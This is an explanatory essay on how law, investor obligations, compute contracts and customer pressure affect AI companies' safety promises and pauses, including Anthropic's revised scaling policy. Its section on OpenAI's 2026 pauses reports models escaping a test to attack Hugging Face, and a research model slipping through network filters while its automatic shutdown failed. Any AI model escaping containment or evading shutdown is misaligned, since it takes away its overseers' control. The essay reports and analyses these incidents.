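The FTC's power over companies' public statements comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

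Suppose an AI company advertises that it deletes chats within 30 days, but mentions only deep in its policy that it keeps flagged chats for two years. A reasonable user could take the advertisement to cover every chat, and many would write less freely if they knew otherwise. The FTC could call the advertisement deceptive, because fine print doesn't correct a misleading headline. Stating the exception prominently would protect the company and still let it monitor chats.

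The same law limits how a company can back out of a promise. When Gateway Learning quietly rewrote its privacy policy, the FTC objected to applying the changes retroactively. The settlement made the company give up only the $4,608 it had earned from the data, but the objection matters more than the amount. An AI company that discovers a new danger can announce that it will keep conversations from now on, but it has much less freedom to go back through conversations it collected under a promise not to read them.

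Anthropic largely respected that distinction in 2025. Its *Privacy Policy* had promised not to train on users' conversations unless its safety systems flagged them, the user reported them or the user opted in. When it wanted more training data, it asked consumers to choose, applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats, and kept data for five years if the user agreed. But it set the switch to "on" by default, so some people probably agreed without thinking about it.

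Snapchat told users that their photos and videos would vanish a few seconds after the recipient opened them. In May 2014, the FTC alleged that recipients could easily keep them, for example by opening them in another company's app that ignored the timer. Snapchat had also stored videos in an unprotected part of the recipient's phone. The FTC said the company kept making the promise after a security researcher warned it about the problem.

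Snapchat paid no fine in its settlement, but it agreed not to misrepresent how well it protected users' privacy, to set up a privacy programme and to let an independent expert check it for 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can fine one that breaks a settlement. It was able to fine Facebook $5 billion in 2019 because the company was already under a 2012 order. State attorneys general can often seek money without an earlier order. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety, according to AsiaOne.

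The FTC is now examining what AI companies have said about safety. It has been investigating OpenAI since 2023 (Claims Journal, 2025) and opened a wider investigation in the summer of 2026. In October, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover privacy policies as well as safeguards, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Investigators can check whether a company believed its own advertising by comparing its marketing materials with its internal records of incidents.

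On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. A subpoena only gathers evidence and doesn't mean either company broke the law.

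### More careful or only vaguer

A company that fears a deception case can either make its claim true or stop making the claim. Changing the words usually costs much less. When Snapchat settled with the FTC, it said it had already resolved most of the agency's concerns by improving the wording of its privacy policy, app description and notices to users. More accurate wording helped people who had relied on the timer when sending intimate photos, but it didn't make those photos harder to save.

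Enforcement can still change what a company does as well as what it says. Snapchat also had to run its privacy programme and submit to two decades of checks. Vagueness isn't a complete defence either, because the FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement makes. A company that advertises its chatbot with pictures of happy families and calls it "responsible" may still have told parents that it's safe for their children.

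The worst outcome for safety would be for companies to test less so that they have fewer failures to hide, or to publish less about their tests so that nobody can call the tests inadequate. Enforcers can make this less likely by treating silence about a known danger as seriously as a false claim, and by being more lenient with companies that report their own failures. The FTC's standard already covers misleading omissions. Nobody has systematically compared AI companies' promises before and after enforcement, so the overall effect of enforcement is still unclear.

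Customers' bargaining power probably matters as much as the law. Banks obtained precise terms from Anthropic about who holds the data and the keys, and who may look at the data. OpenAI wrote that its business customers had asked for predictability "loud and clear", and promised to explain what any update would mean for its existing commitments. Teenagers and free users can't negotiate such terms, so a regulator who insists on specific promises may be their only substitute for bargaining power.

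## Obligations to investors, computing suppliers and large customers

Like banks, cloud providers and investors are powerful organisations with a claim on an AI company. Cloud providers build data centres because the company has promised to pay for them, and investors buy its shares because they expect growth. The sums are large enough to affect whether the company can afford to stop when it finds a danger.

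### Paying for computing in advance

A data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, so its owner, and often the owner's lenders, want a customer who has promised to pay for years. Long-term computing contracts therefore tend to include a take-or-pay clause, under which the customer pays for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. In return, the customer usually gets a lower price and a secure supply of scarce chips. Gas producers have long used take-or-pay clauses because they would not lay a pipeline without a guaranteed buyer.

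Suppose a company has monthly revenue of 4 and spends 3 on computing. It finds a danger and makes a safety stop, which halves its revenue to 2 for three months. If the company pays only for the computing it uses, its computing bill also halves, to 1.5. If its payments are fixed, the bill stays at 3, which is more than its revenue.

| Per month | Normal | Stop, flexible computing | Stop, fixed payments |
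|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Computing | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Left over | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Net loss over three months, compared with normal | – | 1.5 | 6 |

A three-month stop costs the company four times as much if its computing payments are fixed, because under flexible payments a smaller bill would offset three quarters of the lost revenue. With fixed payments, the company also needs 3 in savings or loans to get through the stop.

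Fixed computing payments change which dangers the company will act on. If the company bears a fifth of the harm its model causes, it gains from stopping when the expected harm is above 7.5 with flexible computing, but above 30 with fixed payments. The gap widens if some customers leave for good. If a tenth of revenue never comes back, the company loses another 4.8 over the following year with fixed payments, compared with 1.2 if it can reduce its computing to match.

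It costs the company much less to stop only training. Suppose 2 of the 3 it spends on computing goes on training new models. Existing customers keep paying, so revenue stays at 4. The company still has to pay that 2 because its payments are fixed, but it pays no more than it had planned, and it may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve customers. Its main loss is the delay to its next model, which is minor if the stop lasts a week but serious if it lasts a year.

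A contract's total value is a poor guide to how firmly it binds. Willison (2026) highlighted a passage in a SpaceX filing about computing it supplies to Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in all, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore cancel at any time and owe only about $3.75 billion more. The right to cancel would be valuable in a stop of a year or more, but useless in a three-month stop, because the payments would end just as Anthropic needed the computers again.

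### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe

Anthropic disclosed its obligations on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, much of which Anthropic must pay for whether or not it uses the computing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give totals that differ from Kahn's, because the three articles count different things in the same document.

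| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Future cloud computing | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | Computing and infrastructure, including capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and leases of chips | Kahn |
| Roughly $800 billion | All computing commitments | Mowshowitz |

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on cloud computing than its customers have committed to spend with it. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. Its cloud commitments alone were about 44 times that. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments,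 and that it expected its growth rate to decline.

To narrow the gap, Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend they can't cancel. These deals would steady its income during a stop. But a customer who has prepaid for a model has stronger grounds to complain if Anthropic withdraws it, so the contracts need to specify what happens in that case.

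For now, Anthropic could afford a long stop. According to Forlini, it had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Half that revenue would still have covered the computing bill, but not wages and other expenses as well. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its cash at $131 billion. Losing half its revenue for those three months would have cost about $8.4 billion, or 6 percent of that cash. The November listing then raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

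This cushion will shrink as the larger contracts begin. Spread evenly over ten years, $475 billion would be $47.5 billion a year, about twice the rate at which Anthropic was spending on computing in the second quarter. The actual contracts run from one to 20 years, so the amount due in a given year could be much higher or lower.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and the figures it has given investors are mostly plans. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a computing figure of $600 billion in February 2026 and put it at $856 billion in a presentation by July. The figures cover different periods, but OpenAI changed its target by hundreds of billions of dollars within months, so it is not yet legally bound to all of it.

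OpenAI depends more on investors than Anthropic does. In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The July presentation projected that OpenAI would use up $278 billion in cash. CNBC reported in February that OpenAI was aiming for more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030, over 21 times its 2025 figure. Missing such a target would not breach a contract, but it could make the next round of investment smaller or more expensive.

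Some of the investment also comes with conditions. When Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, it provided $15 billion at first and made the other $35 billion depend on conditions that neither company spelled out. Press reports at the time suggested a stock market listing could be one of them. If so, Altman's decision to delay the listing until OpenAI could make confident safety decisions may also have delayed some of its funding. In late October, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the listing in 2027.

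Once a company goes public, its shareholders can punish it for a safety stop by selling their shares within minutes. They can also sue if the company misled them about its risks, but normally not just because a cautious decision lowered profits. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who bought shares after that warning would struggle to argue that a safety stop was unexpected.

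Anthropic's founders also hold a special class of share that lets them largely control the company, as Mowshowitz explains, so disappointed shareholders can't easily replace them, whether their decisions are cautious or reckless. Employees who own shares may also dislike a halt in development that lowers the share price, even if they joined the company for its mission.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

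OpenAI stopped some of its work twice within two months, which suggests that these obligations do not make it impossible to stop. If they did, OpenAI should have been among the last companies to stop.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause came after OpenAI models escaped from a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," it wrote, in a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on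 hold.

On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

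This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also decided to start a new run with further safety work instead of resuming training of the model that had escaped, so it gave up some computing it had already paid for. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that by November it had built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

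| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks | About 11 days |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| What continued | Other training; ChatGPT and the API | ChatGPT and the API |

Both pauses affected only training. OpenAI's products stayed on the market and customers kept paying, so the pauses cost the company less than withdrawing products would have. Mowshowitz counts Astra's quality among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, so the August pause can't have kept that model from customers for long.

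The pauses therefore show that a company with huge computing bills can stop training. They are much weaker evidence that it could stop for six months or withdraw a popular product. No outsider can tell whether OpenAI resumed on 1 October because it had fixed the problem, because idle computers were costing it money, or both. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), but it judged for itself whether it had met that condition.

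OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. It announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and it was already facing a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face attack. Another escape the following week could have harmed the company far more than losing 11 days of training. A danger that only the company knew about would be a harder test of its willingness to pause.

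Financial strength doesn't reliably predict which companies will stop. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion, yet Altman wrote in August that it would "act unilaterally" until the whole field agreed on safety standards. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as ruling out most of the slowdown the company has advocated unless the rest of the industry joins in. Anthropic said it worried that rivals would overtake it, which would be a concern even if it owed its suppliers nothing.

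On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies permanently.

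OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that a model isn't safe just because it stays internal. Anthropic's point is sound, because the model that escaped on 20 September had never gone on sale.

A model kept for internal use can speed up a company's research, but it brings in no subscription revenue. If Anthropic had to keep its best models internal, it would have to pay computing bills sized for rapid growth by selling weaker models, while rivals might sell better ones. The Axios report doesn't establish that this pressure has led either company to release a model its staff thought unsafe. It does suggest that a stop in which a company gives up sales is no longer a remote possibility.

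### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A large customer can pressure a company more directly, by demanding that it remove its safety limits. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy applied to the work and prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

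In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Defense Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The department said it had no interest in using AI for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons without human involvement. It argued that elected governments and the law should set the limits on military action, and that a private supplier shouldn't have a veto. This is a serious argument, because a commander can't easily plan around a tool whose maker may object to the plan.

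Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Amodei also thought current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he didn't object to such weapons in principle. He offered to help the department with research on improving reliability.

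Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He threatened either to compel the company's cooperation under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger. On 26 February he wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

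The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours OpenAI had its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its deal also excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though it accepted the "lawful use" wording that Anthropic had refused. It added stronger language on surveillance a few days later, after criticism.

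The department gave itself six months to phase out Claude. Although it had called the model a security risk, it relied on it too heavily to remove it immediately.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts in March because the government had used two laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures in the case before her. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies but remained shut out of defence contracts. In October it still listed the dispute among its business risks, as Nolan reported, although it had by then signed the White House accord on AI safety.

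Anthropic's finance chief told the court in March that the government's response to the refusal could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, because other customers also do business with the military. Yet revenue for the first half of the year rose 1,300 percent to $16.28 billion. It might have grown even faster without the dispute, so the amount lost is unknown, but any loss did not cripple the company.

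The case shows that a growing company can refuse a large customer. Refusing was easier because the whole agreement was worth at most $200 million, or about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in those six months. It also helped that many staff and users admired the decision, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart the weekend after the refusal. A company that got half its income from one government department would have faced a much harder choice.

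Anthropic also had the advantage of defending a limit it had set at the start, while the department wanted to change the existing terms. If Anthropic had allowed any lawful use in 2025 and discovered a year later that Claude was too unreliable for weapons, adding a limit would have taken away something the military had already paid for and built into its plans.

### Boeing's promise to Southwest

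A promise to a large customer gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid a safety measure. In 2011 Southwest Airlines placed the first firm order for the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner its pilots already flew. Boeing agreed to cut the price by $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required flight simulator training, according to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Southwest initially ordered 150 aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose $150 million.

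Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the MAX's nose down without any action by the pilots. The committee published notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting at which staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training. The staff recommended presenting it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the Federal Aviation Administration to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The agency agreed, then decided that pilots who knew the older 737 needed only a computer course. In March 2017 Forkner wrote to a colleague that if a regulator tried to require simulator training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." A few months later Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, considered simulator training for its pilots, and Boeing talked the airline out of it.

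A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots in January 2020.

The documents show that Boeing made the promise, set out to avoid simulator training and played down MCAS partly for that reason. The committee concluded that the rebate gave Boeing a strong financial incentive, but it is harder to show that the rebate itself changed a decision. Boeing was advertising low training costs to every airline, so it would probably have resisted simulator training even without the Southwest clause. The crashes also had causes that the clause can't explain, such as the decision to let MCAS act on data from a single sensor.

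Even so, the clause was dangerous because its cost grew with every aircraft sold, giving Boeing more reason to resist as the MAX succeeded. An AI company would repeat the mistake if it promised business customers a discount whenever its safety filters refused more than a set share of requests. Suppose 100 customers each pay $50 million a year and the discount is 10 percent. Tightening the filters after a new jailbreak is discovered could then cost $500 million a year, and the engineers who proposed it would have to justify that loss to the sales department.

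### Cruise and its expansion targets

Growth targets put less specific pressure on a company, and their effects are harder to trace. General Motors, which owned most of the robotaxi company Cruise, told investors in 2021 that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, set a goal of $1 billion for 2025. By autumn 2023, Cruise was preparing to enter several new cities and losing more than $700 million a quarter.

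On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response at the company's request and published its report in January 2024. It found that senior staff discussed taking the whole driverless fleet off the road the morning after the accident, until they had fixed the software. Vogt and the chief operating officer rejected the idea, and Vogt called the accident an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise employees met regulators that day and tried to show them a video of the accident, but did not tell them directly that the car had dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees already knew.

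California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but it didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Vogt gave the rarity of the accident as his reason for keeping the cars on the road, and didn't mention revenue or new cities. It is reasonable to suspect that Cruise's ambitious targets made that reason easier to accept, but this is an inference from the circumstances. Boeing's meeting notes, by contrast, directly link how it described MCAS to its wish to avoid extra training.

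GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. If Cruise had grounded the fleet on 3 October 2023 and told regulators everything, it would have missed some of its expansion dates, but it might have kept its permits and the regulators' trust.

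## Safety pledges that companies later weakened

The morning after an accident, Cruise's managers had to decide whether to ground their cars, with an expansion already planned. AI companies have tried to make some of their hardest decisions in advance by publishing pledges about what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. A company can still drop such a pledge when keeping it would hurt the business, or keep it long after it has stopped making anyone safer.

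### Anthropic's if-then policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from a frontier company. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic built the RSP out of if-then commitments, which are pledges to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Looking back on the design, Anthropic (2026) gave the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. Such a model would need stricter protection against misuse and theft of its weights. Nobody knew in 2023 when a model would get that far, but Anthropic had to do little to keep the pledge until one came close.

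Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would apply to. It hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could manage alone.

The company first needed ASL-3 in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its newest model would be little help to someone trying to build a chemical or biological weapon. The classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for weapons requests are the best-known result.

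The RSP also implied that Anthropic would have to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy" any model that could do catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

A footnote weakened one of Anthropic's safety pledges by letting the company drop it under stated conditions, and Williams and Freund trace how those conditions broadened. In 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

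Anthropic had also narrowed a requirement shortly before it applied. According to Anthropic's log of changes, version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with a plan to steal the weights, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later the company announced that it had activated ASL-3. The old standard may well have been unrealistic, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting it or weakening it in order to meet it.

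### What replaced the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the implied promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them, so the change affected what it would do about more capable models.

| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards for a more dangerous model aren't ready | Implied promise to pause | No general promise to pause |
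| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Anthropic promises to maintain them |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected of Anthropic at later thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Whatever would keep the risk acceptable | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Public risk assessment | Mostly model by model | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

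Anthropic publishes the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It says they are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to make them easier just because it failed to meet them. The Risk Reports cover powerful models that the company uses only internally as well as those it sells, and in them the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals are doing the same, its board must approve the report.

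Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every frontier developer does, so if a careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. The careful company may also lose its influence over safety research and policy. Anthropic concluded that it could recommend the strictest safeguards to everyone but not promise to adopt them alone.

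Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's policy page still listed 3.4 as current on 2 December.

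An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains a narrow promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition applies. A company in a close race that doesn't know what its rivals are developing could go years without having to delay.

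### Karnofsky's case against the old pledge

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) argued that the old pledge had done some good but was starting to do harm.

He first explained that he wanted the policies to push companies to finish safety work on time, to test measures that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Getting one company to pause while others carried on was never a core goal, and METR's original proposal had included an escape clause for that situation.

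Karnofsky's best evidence that a pledge can work is Claude's resistance to jailbreaks. Researchers developed the classifiers that block jailbreaks largely because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and cloud partners had to run the same safeguards. Many of these people had other priorities, but a published requirement, with a senior officer responsible for it, gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without something very like the RSP, though he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

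The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to steal, which gives the company time to notice. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it took attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

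The pledge stopped helping at the next level. People generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models that needed it might well arrive within two years. The research institute RAND had called its highest security standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to reach that level of security in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline never came, but they no longer had the urgency that had produced the classifiers.

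Karnofsky also thought the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its models. If the company decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would hurt it enormously. He described feeling strong pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made an unreasonable call, and his account doesn't show that the pressure changed a result.

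Anthropic's record gives this some support. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When a company has to make a subjective judgement and one answer could halt its business, it has an incentive to choose the other, even if everyone involved is honest.

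The thresholds were also supposed to serve as a warning to the rest of the world. Karnofsky instead found a wide grey zone in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused alone in that zone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also thought a company near the front of a race was more credible when proposing that everyone slow down.

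Karnofsky concluded from these cases that a safety goal should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that it will still be worth pursuing if circumstances change. Resistance to jailbreaks was ambitious and proved achievable. The ASL-3 security goal could be read in two ways, one achievable but not ambitious and the other ambitious but unrealistic. Protection against the strongest states wasn't close to achievable. He compared the Roadmap's goals to a personal best in running, because a runner goes faster when trying for one than when trying for a world record.

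The test is sensible, but a company that chooses its own goals can easily overrate how ambitious they are. By 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 came out, Anthropic had met two Roadmap goals, one of which was only to launch some research projects. A more demanding goal was to build an automated system that could find as many jailbreaks of Anthropic's weapons classifiers as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, after expressing only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Meeting this goal is better evidence for Karnofsky's approach, although Anthropic assessed the result itself.

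### People who thought the pledge would bind

The official text of the RSP had always allowed changes, but employees had reportedly described the policy as binding. A commenter on Karnofsky's post described more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic staff said the RSP bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When he complained that Anthropic was speeding up AI progress, he wrote, staff told him to hold the company to the RSP rather than to any vague promises it might have made about the pace of progress. He also wrote that they dismissed his warning that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable.

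This is one person's account, but Karnofsky concedes the main point. He says it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". People who defended the company because of that impression can't take back what they said. Some employees may have chosen the job partly because of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the firms they turned down. If a safety practice helps a company recruit, the recruits lose something when the company withdraws it, even if a footnote allowed the withdrawal.

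Critics can also argue that a pledge dropped just before it takes effect never constrained anyone. Anthropic published its difficult judgement about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold two weeks before version 3.0 removed that threshold. Under the old rules, if a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 ended that obligation, though Anthropic wasn't avoiding the subject, since it had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6.

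The criticism fits the promise to pause much better than it fits the rest of the RSP. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards, at some expense, and kept them. But nobody had ever seen the company keep the promise to pause when doing so required a serious sacrifice, and Anthropic might have lost its place at the frontier during a pause of several years.

Karnofsky denies that he waited until the last moment. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, and thought that retreating later would have looked worse. He also rejected keeping the old policy and invoking its escape clause when necessary, because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow and other companies would have learned that a safety pledge can be dropped as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Some of those companies could have drawn the same lesson from version 3.0.

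A flexible policy also leaves a company free to do nothing. Karnofsky agrees that the RSP's text doesn't require the Roadmap or the Risk Reports to be good. He expects outsiders to compare what different companies publish, and committed employees to push for high standards. This might work at a company with many such employees, but it offers little protection at one with few. Karnofsky doubts that anyone could write a policy strict enough to improve a company where nobody cares about safety.

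Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but liked it more after studying it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third option because they had never expected the company to pause and thought that using the escape clause would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small.

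They still saw a real loss, because releasing a dangerous model in breach of a pledge would cause an outcry, while publishing a report that admits the danger probably wouldn't. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They thought Anthropic could have limited the damage with modest unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that if it believes only regulation can solve the collective action problem, it should campaign harder for it.

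Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this, so he sees little harm in admitting it. Regulators might conclude that companies' safety talk means little, or that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and he thinks both conclusions are largely true.

### A threshold met and a training run delayed

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to a threshold that carried demanding requirements under the old one. Version 3.4 treats AI research as dangerously automated if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is probably due to automation. The pace counts as doubled if one year brings as much progress as two used to. For example, if a year's progress is normally equivalent to making models 9 times larger, it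 would have to be equivalent to making them 81 times larger.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

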